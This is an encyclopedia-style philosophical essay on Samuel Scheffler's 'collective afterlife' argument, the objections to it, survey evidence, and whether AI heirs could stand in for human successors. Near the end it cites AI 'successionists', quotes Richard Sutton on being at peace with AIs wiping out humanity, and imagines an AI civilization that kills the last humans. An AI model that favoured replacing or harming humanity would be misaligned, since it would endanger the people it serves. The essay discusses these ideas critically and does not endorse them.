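# The Collective Afterlife and AI Heirs of Humanity

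## Scheffler's argument that present values depend on future people

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses the phrase "the collective afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death. The idea involves nothing supernatural and treats each person's death as final. In *The Afterlife*, the text of two lectures at the University of California, Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) argued that much of what people care about depends on others living on, so many activities would stop seeming worthwhile if humanity were about to end. Philosophers have since asked who would have to live on, and whether artificial beings could take the place of human descendants.

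*Death and the Afterlife* (Scheffler, Frankfurt and colleagues, 2013) contains the lectures, commentaries by four philosophers and a reply. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) used the argument to explain why people have reasons other than moral duty to care about their descendants. Scheffler (2025), in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, suggested that such reasons could motivate people when a sense of obligation is not enough.

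Scheffler's idea has precedents. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, finds one in Hans Morgenthau, a political thinker who argued in 1961 that nuclear war would rob individual lives of meaning because it would break the chain of generations through which people hope to live on in their works. Simone de Beauvoir held a related view, that a project keeps its point only if other people can take it up. Davidson, in a review essay also called *Death and the Afterlife*, points out that environmental ethicists already knew thought experiments much like Scheffler's. Later writers mostly argue about Scheffler's version, though, which begins with an account of what it is to value something.

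### Valuing, and who "we" are

Scheffler separates valuing a thing from believing that it is valuable. Someone can believe that chess is valuable and take no interest in it. A person who values chess shares that belief, but she is also prone to certain emotions about the game, such as pleasure at a fine ending or dismay when the local club closes, and she feels that these emotions are fitting. She also treats facts about chess as reasons for action, so she sees a tournament on Saturday as a reason to keep the day free. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, Scheffler stressed that this is an account of valuing, not of value. It rules out the view that valuing is just a kind of desire or belief, but leaves open what makes anything valuable.

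Scheffler often makes claims in the lectures about what "we" would feel. By "we" he means himself and anyone else who shares the attitudes he describes, however many people that is, and he includes only people who do not expect to survive their own deaths. A reader who doesn't share these attitudes therefore does not refute him, but the argument would lose most of its interest if few people shared them.

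### The doomsday scenario

Scheffler asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a normal life span, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He admits that the story leaves out how they came to know this and whether anyone else knows, and that nobody can check guesses about how people would react. Still, he thinks some reactions are clear enough to learn from.

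Few people would be indifferent to the asteroid just because they would not be alive to see it. So an event after a person's death can matter to that person now. Since they will never experience the event, people must value things other than their own experiences. Scheffler calls this the nonexperiential side of valuing. The distress of knowing about the asteroid is itself an experience, but people feel it because the destruction matters to them.

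Few people would calculate whether the end of the earth was bad on balance before being appalled by it. It would end love, friendship and creativity, but also torture, oppression and pain, and Scheffler does not think it instantly obvious whether the losses would outweigh the gains. He infers from people's reaction that valuing has a nonconsequentialist side, meaning that people do not simply want the best overall outcome. The inference is loose, because people may jump straight to the conclusion that the losses outweigh the gains, or may rank any future with humans in it above any future without them. Scheffler finds both explanations implausible but offers no argument against them.

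Much of the dismay would concern particular people and things, including institutions, practices and ways of life. Scheffler calls this the conservative side of valuing, in a sense unrelated to party politics. He sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. People care about wills and bequests largely because these seem to let them keep looking after what they care about once they can no longer act.

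The news would also weaken people's motivation for some kinds of work, such as looking for a cure for cancer. The cure may be a long way off, and the asteroid makes it much less likely that anyone will ever find it. Even a cure found tomorrow would achieve little of what a researcher hoped for, because most of its value lies in sparing a great many people over a long time. The prospect of her own death doesn't weaken her motivation in this way, since people cheerfully take up such research even though they expect its main benefits to come after they die.

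Scheffler agrees that it is irrational to chase a goal you know you cannot reach, but he does not think this reduces his argument to a trivial point about means and ends. He is surprised by how readily people adopt goals that only others will live to see achieved. He also distinguishes confidence in the future from a mere precondition of caring about anything. A mineral deficiency might cause people to lose faith in their pursuits, but they would not regard the missing mineral as a reason for doing so, as they would the end of humanity.

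### The infertility scenario and the afterlife conjecture

The doomsday scenario is flawed as evidence because the asteroid kills everyone you love who is still alive a month after your death, and horror at that prospect could account for most of the reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), which is set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded human birth. In this scenario nobody has to die early, but no more children are born, so the people now alive are the last generation.

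In this infertility scenario, your friends and family live as long as they would have anyway. There are also no identifiable future victims to grieve for, because the missing people never exist. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, a short newspaper version of the argument from 2013, Scheffler concluded that only the absence of new people dismays us here. He is a little more careful in the longer text, where he grants that many communities and traditions would also die sooner, and that their members would mourn them.

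Theo Faron, the Oxford don who narrates part of James's novel, describes a universal boredom that set in like a disease once people accepted that the infertility was permanent. Suicides increased, and the government opened pornography shops to keep up interest in sex. Scheffler treats this account as a novelist's serious reflection rather than as data. What he takes to be its core he calls the afterlife conjecture: in an infertile world, people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, no longer see reason to engage in many familiar pursuits, and become emotionally detached from many of them.

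The conjecture's wording follows the account of valuing. It predicts that belief, reasons and emotion would all give way, and a person who has lost all three no longer values the activity. The word "many" also matters, because the conjecture does not predict that everything would seem pointless. Scheffler stipulates that it is true and works out what follows, so his later conclusions depend on it, and Susan Wolf, a commentator in the book, doubts that the demoralization would or should last, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*.

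### Which activities are under threat

Scheffler names four kinds of project that the end of humanity would threaten, and Altshuler supplies some homelier examples.

- Goal-directed projects, such as cancer research or work on earthquake safety, aim at results that would now be out of reach. Altshuler includes large campaigns against racial discrimination, whose main benefits lie far ahead.
- Audience-dependent projects succeed, in the eyes of the people who undertake them, only if somebody later reads, hears or looks at the work. Even a drummer who works out a perfect solo and never plans to share it tends to have listeners in mind.
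- Value-sustaining projects keep certain values and practices going over time, as people do when they take part in a tradition. Altshuler's cases are rabbinical study, stamp collecting and Cajun cooking.
- Group-directed projects serve the survival and flourishing of a particular nation or community.

One activity can fall under several of these headings. A scholar who writes the history of a small nation in its own language may want readers, and may also want the language and the nation to survive. The kinds also differ in what they require of later people: a cure needs patients, a novel needs readers, a practice needs people who will keep it up, and a group-directed project needs the group itself to continue.

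James's novel suggests that the damage would go further. Faron tries to enjoy books, music, food, wine and nature, but rarely succeeds. These activities do not obviously require a future, so Scheffler is more cautious about them. He proposes that people regard enjoyment and understanding as parts of a good human life, and that they may tacitly picture such a life as one link in a chain of generations. If so, we cannot assume that reading *The Catcher in the Rye*, understanding quantum mechanics or eating an excellent meal would be as rewarding for the last people on earth as it is for us. He expects some readers to find this implausible, but his conjecture does not depend on it. He also allows that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would probably keep much of its importance.

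### Three ways of depending on the future

Scheffler distinguishes three theses about how what matters depends on the collective afterlife. The attitudinal thesis is that things matter to us because we are confident that others will live on, and that many things would matter less to us if we lost that confidence. The evaluative thesis is that things are valuable only if others really will live on. The justificatory thesis is that we have good reason to attach importance to things only if there really is a collective afterlife.

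Scheffler separates the theses with a thought experiment about a drug. Someone in the infertile world, whose work has come to seem worthless, is offered a pill that will make them believe, falsely, that humanity has a future. Scheffler thinks that, before taking it, they would expect the pill to make them believe their work was valuable again, but not to make it valuable. This indicates that people take the value of what they do to depend on the actual future and not on their state of mind.

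In a variant, an all-powerful being offers to make things matter to you again in one of two ways. It can restore future generations along with your justified belief in them, or give you the drug. Few people would regard these as equally good. After you took the drug, your activities would matter to you, but you would be mistaken to let them matter.

If the afterlife conjecture is true, it directly supports the attitudinal thesis, which is a claim about psychology. It gives only indirect support to the claim that people tacitly accept the evaluative and justificatory theses, and people could be wrong to accept them. People with depression, for example, often find nothing worth doing, but that does not make the activities any less valuable.

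Scheffler recognizes that people might lose confidence in activities that are still valuable. He thinks the last generation would plainly not be mistaken to lose confidence in cancer research, or in projects meant to secure the future of a community. He is less sure about intellectual work. If a historian in the infertile world lost faith in a planned study of Bulgarian military history, one might say that the study was as valuable as ever and the historian was too dejected to see it. Or one might say the historian had discovered that the value of such research had always depended on its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler is drawn to both descriptions. In the later interview with Marshall, he said more firmly that people's loss of confidence would be justified in a wide range of cases. He added that the reaction would be worth knowing about even if it were a mistake, because many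 people do not realize how much they care about the future of humanity. By contrast, we already know that people love their families, so we learn nothing new about them from their grief at a death.

The drug case does not close the gap, because it too shows only what people believe about value. The evaluative thesis is most secure where a project clearly needs later people to succeed. For history, philosophy or a good dinner, Scheffler offers an attractive description of how things might look to the last generation, but someone who describes them differently has not overlooked any fact.

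### The limits of egoism

Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet nobody lists this among the world's major problems. In the infertile world, the same people die at the same ages, except that nobody comes after them. If the conjecture is right, they would regard that as a catastrophe and lose much of their ability to care about other things. Scheffler concludes that in one respect the arrival of strangers who do not yet exist matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. In the newspaper essay, Scheffler writes that "virtually everyone depends on the future existence of strangers," and applies the point even to a tycoon who lives for his own glory, whose ambitions might seem empty to him if humanity were about to disappear.

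Perhaps we react differently to our own deaths and to human extinction only because we are used to the idea of dying. We grow up knowing that we will die, whereas the characters in James's novel grew up expecting humanity to continue and then learned otherwise. Scheffler replies that people who had known from childhood that they were the last generation would be no better off, because they would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Both the objection and the reply are guesses, and Scheffler supports his with little more than his sense of what is plausible.

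Scheffler has a better answer to the suggestion that the dismay is selfish. He grants that selfish worry explains part of it. The youngest people in the infertile world would grow old with nobody to feed or nurse them. Foreseeing this, they might refuse to support their elders, who might in turn refuse to support theirs, until everyone was affected. But if selfish worry were the whole explanation, and preprogrammed robots could look after the last humans in comfort, people could contemplate the end of humanity as calmly as they now contemplate their own deaths. Scheffler finds that incredible.

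Scheffler mainly argues that the end of humanity threatens our ability to go on caring about things more than our own deaths do. This doesn't mean that people work harder for posterity than for themselves, though he thinks that motivation sometimes follows. He would without hesitation choose to die sooner while humanity survives over living longer as the only person left on earth. He attributes this less to altruism than to the conviction that almost nothing would matter in a world without other people. The philosopher Niko Kolodny proposed a cleaner test, in which you could live to old age among other people but humanity would perish when you did. A wish to avoid loneliness would not fully explain why someone would still choose to die sooner so that humanity could continue.

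The robots in Scheffler's reply only nurse the last humans, but other robots might outlast humanity and carry on its science, art and ways of life. Some people advocate creating such AI heirs. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, redefines the collective afterlife so that "human-like beings" are enough, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls some of the keenest advocates "AI successionists". Scheffler, in a brief note on nonhuman persons, doubts that a new species would seem as good to us as our own. Would people in the infertile world regain their confidence if they knew that AI heirs were coming, or do the survivors have to be human?

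## How far the dependence goes

AI heirs, like successors of any kind, could restore only what the end of humanity would take from people's lives. That would be little if most of what makes a life worthwhile would survive in an infertile world. Scheffler's conjecture is about "many" activities, and much of the later debate has been about how many.

### Things that would matter anyway

Scheffler himself exempts relief from severe pain and, less confidently, friendship. People in an infertile world would probably turn to each other for comfort, so friendship might matter more. But friends usually share interests beyond the friendship itself. Two people who met through a local history society may find each other less interesting once neither cares about local history.

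A stranger exception is the collective afterlife itself, which would still matter to people who knew there would be none. People in the infertile world would be distressed that nobody was coming after them, and they wouldn't be if future generations mattered only to people who expected them to exist.

A Monopoly player who wants to put a hotel on a square never thought the hotel mattered outside the game, so human extinction cannot make it any more pointless. Scheffler remarks that pain relief is independent of the future because it matters so much, while moves in a game are independent of it because they matter so little. The last generation might still stop playing, since games are partly a rest from things that matter, and a rest may lose its appeal when there is little to rest from. Or people might play more because they have nothing better to do, just as James's characters lavish attention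 on dolls and pets because there are no babies.

### Whether people would get over it

Harry Frankfurt, one of the commentators in *Death and the Afterlife*, would add making art to the list, because the work is fulfilling in itself. Altshuler replies that losing all prospect of a future audience might make art "somewhat less motivating", which is a modest loss. Susan Wolf thinks personal relationships might become more important. Altshuler reports Scheffler's answer that we value them partly for their place in a good life, and that the last generation might have a very different idea of a good life.

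Wolf goes further than Frankfurt. She agrees that the news would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it", as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports. They could still make beautiful things, learn, and help each other. Scheffler thinks this underrates how much people take for granted. In his view, people judge what is important within the frame of humanity's continuing history, and without that frame their sense of importance would start to erode.

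Neither side can prove its forecast, but Wolf has a strong argument about helping others. Scheffler accepts that relief from pain would still matter, and if it does, so does relieving someone else's pain. A last generation would have plenty of pain to relieve as it grew old with no younger people around.

One can also read the infertility scenario as evidence against Scheffler. People in it still have decades of ordinary life, enough time to change what they care about. A mathematician might drop a research program that needs another century and pick a problem she can finish, or continue the program because she likes thinking about it. The Stoics and Epicureans based their accounts of the good life on how a person lives now. The very last survivors would be lonely, but because they lacked company rather than because no generations would follow them.

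Scheffler could accept most of this. He predicts that people would lose interest in many *familiar* pursuits, which would be true of a population that had to find new ones. So the last generation could still have good lives even if his conjecture is true.

### How people ought to react

Scheffler mainly predicts how people would react. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, asks how they ought to react, and assumes that society holds together because a collapse would obviously be bad for everyone.

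Timmerman imagines an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The guests will still enjoy the sculpture just as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to value the job less. Scheffler could say that she was also contributing to the tradition of sculpture, which will now end. Timmerman accepts that reasonable people disagree about this, but anyone who thinks Alice's work has lost some of its value still has to explain why, given that nobody will get less from the sculpture than she expected.

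Timmerman points out that most jobs, unlike cancer research, mainly serve people who are already alive. Even people who lose a future-directed project may be able to make up for the loss. Suppose a young cancer researcher reasonably expects her life to have a certain total value, then learns that humanity has become infertile, which makes her research worth less than she thought. Taking up other projects compensates her if they bring the total back to at least what she expected.

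Timmerman thinks such projects would be plentiful. Therapists would be in great demand, and so would advisers who help people change careers. Nobody would have to save fuel or water for posterity. Most importantly, people could still help the more than one billion who, by his count, live in extreme poverty. He argues that someone with even a moderate income can save hundreds of lives by giving to the right charities.

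Some of these projects would run out. Timmerman's list includes finding homes for adopted children and saving poor children from early death, but an infertile world would have no children left in less than twenty years. He restricts his claim to cases where most people have many years to live and the population starts out as large as it is today. He also argues only that compensation would be available. A researcher might be too dejected to retrain, so Scheffler could be right about what she would feel even if Timmerman is right about what she should do. Timmerman's argument therefore mainly undermines the justificatory thesis, at least for work that serves the living.

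Timmerman still thinks people would have reason to grieve. He describes a family who study art for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go on bicycle tours and other outings instead, and have a better holiday than the one they planned, but they are still right to be sorry about the Louvre. Likewise, people who have arranged their lives around having children have reason to grieve at infertility even if something equally good replaces parenthood.

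He also gives a reason for regret that doesn't depend on anyone's own plans. Suppose overwhelming evidence shows that intelligent beings will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. Then astronomers discover that a black hole will destroy the planet just before life begins. Nobody on earth is worse off, and the beings never exist to be harmed, yet indifference seems the wrong response. The world will contain much less good than people had reason to expect, and human extinction would be regrettable in the same way.

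Timmerman, citing the philosopher Johansson, mentions one more project for a last generation, which is to give human civilization a good ending. The asteroid may horrify us partly because it would stop everything overnight, with nothing finished. An infertile humanity would have decades to settle its quarrels and arrange care for the last old people. A good ending would still leave a cancer cure without patients, and Scheffler can point out that extinction dismays us in the infertility scenario even though nobody dies violently. But if people want, among other things, for the human story to end well, they can work toward that without successors.

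### Whether strangers matter more than ourselves

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that Scheffler commits a fallacy when he concludes that future strangers matter more to us, in one respect, than our own survival. Scheffler contrasts our calm about everyone's eventual death with our horror at the infertile world, but in that world everyone now alive dies and nobody replaces them. The catastrophe may lie in the combination of these two losses, in which case Scheffler's contrast doesn't show which one is worse.

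Hiller sets out the possibilities with made-up values:

| | New generations keep coming | No new generations |
|---|---|---|
| Present people live on indefinitely | 11,000 | not known |
| Present people live normal lives | 10,000 (the actual world) | 100 (the infertile world) |

In the left-hand column, losing indefinite life lowers the value by 1,000. In the bottom row, losing future generations lowers it by 9,900. If the two values simply add up, the unknown cell, indefinite life without future generations, would be 1,100, and future generations would seem to be worth far more than indefinite life. But that cell could just as well be 10,500, in which case people would care more about their own survival than about future generations.

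Hiller compares this to crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples hardly matters if the traveler still has the oranges, but losing the oranges as well is fatal. That does not make oranges more valuable than apples, because the traveler could have lost them in the other order.

Hiller argues that it matters how people would value such a world, even though nobody can live indefinitely. Scheffler claims to have uncovered people's deep values, and these might look different if indefinite life were possible. Hiller suspects that many people would choose the world in the unknown cell over the actual one, but he regards this as an empirical question.

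The philosopher Mark Johnston, writing in Boston Review, also finds the comparison unfair. Readers picture the end of humanity vividly, but they only infer that everyone they love will die. He suggests a more even test, in which everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in sixty minutes. You can save them, but if you do, humanity will perish after they have all died natural deaths. This test still needs adjusting, because future people far outnumber anyone's friends. After evening up the numbers, Johnston admits he does not know what he would choose.

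Wolf and Frankfurt doubt that the dismay shows any concern for others. If human extinction would destroy my ability to value things, I have a selfish reason to hope it does not happen. Johnston notes that this reason might extend only a few generations ahead, which would not help people further off. Scheffler replies that it matters little whether we call this "egoism", since people would still be surprisingly vulnerable to the fate of strangers.

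These objections weaken the comparison much more than they weaken the conjecture, because people cannot in fact live indefinitely, and future generations are the only continuation they can count on. Hiller's desert example also bears on AI heirs. If the long survival of present people could replace future generations, as apples can replace oranges, then perhaps many activities need only somebody to carry them on, and not new human beings in particular.

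### How long the future has to last

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977), nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The doctor tells him this won't happen for billions of years. But humanity is certain to end eventually, so if an early end would deprive our activities of value, why doesn't a late one?

Scheffler takes it as a fact that humanity's distant end does not trouble us much. People seem to need humanity to last for a healthy, indefinitely long time after their deaths, but they do not need it to last forever. He admits that he has no real justification for this attitude, and guesses that we do not know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters. Wolf, by contrast, argues that since Alvy has good reason to do some useful homework even though the universe will end, he would still have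 reason to do it if the end were much closer, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Johnston uses this difficulty to object to Scheffler's whole view. He says we need more from the future than humanity's survival. Learning that our descendants would be docile food for aliens, or rival mafia families fighting across the galaxy, would demoralize us at least as much as learning that we would have none. So if our lives depend on the future for their value, they must depend on later people having valuable lives too. But then the last generation cannot have valuable lives, because nobody comes after it. Neither can the generation before it, which depends on the last, and so on back to the first. Human life would be a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays each investor with the next one's money and works only as long as new investors keep arriving. Danaher later made this objection part of his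 case for artificial offspring.

Johnston responds by denying that value depends so heavily on the future. He grants that many long-term plans presuppose a future, but says that the joys of eating, talking, making love, raising children and listening to music do not. People have already had a great deal of such joy, and nothing that happens later can cancel it.

In *Flourishing and Finitude*, Kauppinen (2014) finds it somewhat shallow to fall back on present pleasures, and tries to defend a form of dependence that does not collapse. He first responds to Alvy by arguing that every activity has a meaning horizon, a span of future generations beyond which further generations add nothing to its significance. A cure for cancer has more point if it will help ten generations than if it will help one. But if helping 101 generations has no more point than helping 100, it makes no difference to the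 researcher whether the 101st exists. Kauppinen says he would carry on as before if he learned that humanity would end in 3,000 years.

The horizon does not stop the regress by itself, because the last generation still has nobody after it. So Kauppinen also changes what we need from later people. We need only a realistic prospect that what we do, individually or together, will make a positive difference to them, even if they do not flourish. The second-to-last generation can meet that condition by teaching and helping the last, and earlier generations can meet it more fully. Only the last generation misses out, and its loss does not spread to the generations before it.

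Kauppinen supports this with a case he calls a Reset Event. A catastrophe wipes out every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies, whom friendly animals raise. Their descendants develop something like science and art, and may flourish, but nothing we did has any influence on them. He thinks this would be about as demoralizing as doomsday, even though the species survives.

His reply answers the Ponzi charge but is less convincing about the last generation, whose lives he suspects would be "quite meaningless", if not worthless. He leaves open why making a lasting difference should matter so much, so Wolf can insist that people who love and help their contemporaries are missing less than he supposes.

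### Evidence about reactions to extinction

Psychologists have mostly studied how bad people think extinction would be, which is only part of Scheffler's conjecture. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80 percent or from 80 percent to everyone. Choosing the second step means treating extinction as uniquely bad. The study included 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and it had several versions, including one in which the victims were zebras. The table gives the share who chose the second step in the versions with human victims.

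| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survival would lead to a very long, far better future | 77% | 67% |

The second version is the closest to the infertility scenario. If people thought that most of what they value depends on a human future, we would expect a clear majority to say that the final step was worse. Fewer than half did in Britain and fewer than a third in the United States, where the difference from the first version was not statistically significant. But a short reminder about the future changed many people's answers, which fits Scheffler's view that we seldom notice how much we rely on it. The last row also supports Johnston's point that the quality of the future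 matters as well as its existence.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer surveys in which about two-thirds of Americans and 70 percent of Chinese participants thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. Roughly a fifth to a quarter thought it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The samples were small, and people may have ranked extinction low only because it seems unlikely to happen soon.

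People's behavior may reveal more than their survey answers. Hiller points out that people's consumer choices and treatment of the climate suggest little concern for distant generations, although psychologists since Erik Erikson have found that many people come to care more about the next generation as they age.

The nearest thing to an observed doomsday comes from a computer game. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) studied 81,174 players during an eleven-week test of the online fantasy game ArcheAge, after which the company was going to delete every character and all their property. About 275 million records of player behavior showed no general breakdown. As the end approached, players largely stopped completing quests and improving their characters, but they sent each other more messages and formed more groups, and their chat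 became slightly more positive. Killings of fellow players became relatively more common toward the end, though only 334 players committed any in the last two weeks.

This looks rather like a compromise between Scheffler and Wolf, since long-term projects faded and company became more important. But the players had real lives to go back to. They also lost their own characters at the same moment as everyone else's, so their behavior may reflect their own end, having nobody come after them, or both. A direct test of the conjecture would have to separate these effects, and measure both whether people lost interest in their work and how bad they judged the ending to be.

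### What successors would have to supply

A person in pain needs a nurse now, and a machine could do that job even if it stopped working on the day the last human died. The same is true of a chess partner or someone to talk to. If the last generation could make good lives out of such things, they would not need AI *heirs* to keep their lives from being empty.

We might still have reason to want heirs. Timmerman's lost planet example suggests that extinction would be bad partly because so many good lives would never be lived, regardless of how it affected the value of our own. AI heirs could make up for some of that loss if they had good lives, even if they never read our novels.

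For work that does depend on the future, Kauppinen's account does not require successors to last for billions of years. A few thousand might be long enough to outlast the effects of anything we do. But our efforts would have to be able to make a difference to them, so an artificial civilization that started from nothing would be no better than the children of the Reset Event. Even heirs who inherited everything might be the wrong beneficiaries for some projects. For example, machines that cannot get cancer would not benefit from a cure.

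## What has to survive: humans, persons or sharers of our values

In most of the lectures "people" and "human beings" mean the same thing, but in a long footnote to the first one Scheffler pulls them apart. He imagines that humans are about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman person will suddenly emerge on earth as they go. Would knowing this restore our confidence in the value of what we do? He sees three possibilities:

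- If the newcomers would restore it, perhaps we care about the survival of persons, of whatever species.
- If they would not, perhaps we care about human beings in particular.
- Or perhaps we care about people who share our values and try to carry on our traditions and ways of life. Human survival would then be neither necessary nor sufficient, because nonhuman persons with our values might do just as well, and humans without them would be no help.

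Scheffler doesn't settle on any one of these. In his view, most of us hope our successors will hold the values we care about most, but this isn't the only reason we care whether humanity survives. We want humanity to go on even though we know its values and cultures will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always welcome. A devout villager in 1400 would have found much of modern life appalling, but might still have preferred it to a world without people.

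The point about changing values shows that we want more from the future than likeness to us, but it doesn't show that the other thing we want is membership of the human species. Each of those changed generations will have grown up among the one before it, and the villager's preference could rest on that link as easily as on biology.

Scheffler concludes that nonhuman persons "might provide some consolation" if humans died out. The degree of consolation would depend on what they were like and how their history related to ours. He doubts that their existence would seem just as good as our own survival, partly because he doubts we could picture ourselves as having a place in their world. He also says that these are empirical questions about how people would react, and that they are extremely hard to answer.

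### Consolation and equivalence

Heirs offer consolation if they make human extinction less bad than it would be if nobody followed us. Having heirs is equivalent to human survival only if we would have no reason to prefer that humans survive. A couple who retire from their restaurant may be glad that a stranger is taking it over and keeping the menu, and still wish their daughter had wanted it. Consolation also comes in degrees, since the couple would be less pleased with a buyer who kept only the name.

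Neither standard quite matches Scheffler's starting question, which is about our confidence in the value of our activities. A novelist in the infertile world might find writing worthwhile again after learning that nonhuman readers were coming, and still think it a terrible pity that there would be no human ones. AI heirs could therefore restore much of what the afterlife conjecture says we would lose, even if they were not equivalent to human survival. Scheffler's doubt about "just as good" leaves this possibility open.

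His remark about history matters especially for AI. Suppose two AI civilizations are equally wise, happy and fond of Mozart, but one cared for the last humans through old age and the other killed them. Most people would surely take more comfort in the first. Horror at the killing explains some of the difference, but even someone reading about both civilizations long afterwards might hesitate to call the killers our heirs.

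### Descent

In his 2018 book, Scheffler wrote of our reasons for wanting "the chain of human generations" to continue. This suggests a fourth condition, that successors must descend from us. Crocker (2021) quotes the relevant passages in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, a blog essay on the book. Scheffler describes future people as a succession of generations, each produced by the previous one "in the familiar way". He adds that humanity's survival requires more than human beings existing at some time in the future. They must also be "causally related in familiar ways" to the people before and after them.

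Scheffler gives no importance to any particular line of descent, including his own, and he calls it reductionist to see our successors only as biological descendants. Crocker agrees on this much. He thinks he would be almost as interested in how humanity fared many centuries from now if he learned that it would include none of his descendants.

In *On maximizing happiness*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978) confessed to a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for the continuation of human life. He wanted there to be animals descended from his own species, or from some of his contemporaries, rather than animals that fit some biological or psychological description. On this wording, our descendants would still count if they evolved into a different species, but creatures exactly like us who had evolved on another planet would not.

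Bennett had reason to call his preference unprincipled, since he denied that the happiness of possible people gives us any reason to create them, and so could not appeal to the good lives that extinction would prevent. Knutzen (2023) observes in *Unfinished Business* that Bennett does not seem to think his preference ought to convince anyone else. He could not point to any mistake made by a person who lacks it and would be just as happy with successors of another kind.

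Some AI researchers think that machines can be our descendants too. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reposts an interview in which Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, likened AIs to children. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". The comparison with children has some basis, since we make these systems and train them largely on what people have written, much as children learn to talk from the adults around them. But this is not reproduction in a familiar way, and a machine is not one of Bennett's animals. Whether AI meets the descent condition depends on how strictly we read the word "familiar".

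### Humans without our culture, and aliens with it

Crocker thinks that being human should carry very little weight. He tests Scheffler's view with science fiction cases, starting with one in which aliens kidnap the residents of Calgary or Kathmandu and raise their children in total ignorance of human culture. The children are human beings, persons and biological descendants of people now alive, but they share none of our projects or aspirations. In Crocker's view, we might still love them as fellow humans, want them to be well and even send them care packages, from which the aliens would remove every trace of culture. But he thinks we would no longer have the reasons that come from belonging to one continuing culture.

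In Crocker's story the rest of humanity is still on earth. It would be a version of the infertility scenario if everyone the aliens left behind became infertile, making the captives the only human future. Their survival would seem to offer some consolation, but very little to a historian or a composer. The captives are in much the same position as the children in Kauppinen's Reset Event, whom nothing we did can influence.

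Crocker goes slightly too far when he says that the captives' future would give our own projects no further point. Some projects, such as cancer research, depend on the survival of human bodies but not of human culture. If the aliens would pass on a cure, a cancer researcher's work could help the captives as much as anyone, and she would have nearly as much reason to continue it as before.

In Crocker's opposite case, the youngest people in James's infertile world are in their seventies when aliens crash-land on Earth. The aliens are curious, energetic and good at languages. They had little culture to occupy them on the voyage and expect never to see their own kind again, so they eagerly take up human culture. Soon they are arguing with the old people about whether Hamlet was really mad, and one is helping a man with his collection of beer bottle caps. The aliens are not descended from humans.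 Crocker thinks the last people might still regret the end of their species, but less than if their whole culture died with them.

The example strongly supports the importance of shared culture, because the aliens would comfort us even though they are neither human nor descended from humans. It doesn't show that they would be equivalent to human successors. Crocker doesn't claim that they would be, and he grants that some regret would remain. Scheffler had already allowed that nonhuman persons might console us, so the two differ mainly over how much of our concern for the future depends on culture and how much on future human generations.

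Crocker's aliens not only enjoy *Hamlet* but also know the last humans personally and learn from them. It would be a harder test if they arrived a century after the last human died and learned about us from our libraries, or if they had never heard of us and merely happened to have similar values. Scheffler describes people who share our values as trying, among other things, to carry on our traditions, which beings who had never heard of us could not do. If we would find the library version less comforting than Crocker's, then personal contact with our successors matters as well as what they value.

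Two more of his examples concern descent. He imagines scientists cloning humans from Egyptian mummies, or from the bones of very early *Homo sapiens* found at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Although this would be an unfamiliar way of producing a generation, he sees no reason why we should care less about the clones as members of our species. He also thinks we would not despair if our culture were going to be lost for several generations, provided that people would eventually have it again and value it. Both examples count against a strict requirement of an unbroken chain. They are weaker objections to Bennett's view, since he could accept the clones because they come from human cells.

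### Five kinds of successor

The table applies the four conditions to Scheffler's caregiver robots and to four other possible successors. "Culturally severed humans" are people in the position of Crocker's captives.

| Successor | Human? | Persons? | Share our values? | Descended from us? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver robots | No | No | No, they follow a program | No, though we built them |
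| Unrelated nonhuman persons | No | Yes | Not at first, but they might learn them | No |
| AI that shares our values | No | Only if it has a person's mental capacities | Yes, if it can value anything | Not in a familiar way |
| Uploads | Disputed | Only if the copy has a mind | Yes at first, if it has a mind | Copied from humans, not born to them |
| Culturally severed humans | Yes | Yes | No | Yes by birth, no by upbringing |

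Scheffler first thought of the caregiver robots as pure science fiction, then found news reports about Toyota's plans for robotic nurses and about robots that already helped old people in Japan. Caregiver robots are not human, are not persons and do not share our values. Scheffler is convinced that extinction would still be a catastrophe if they looked after us, but we can't infer from this how we should regard AI heirs who were persons and shared our values.

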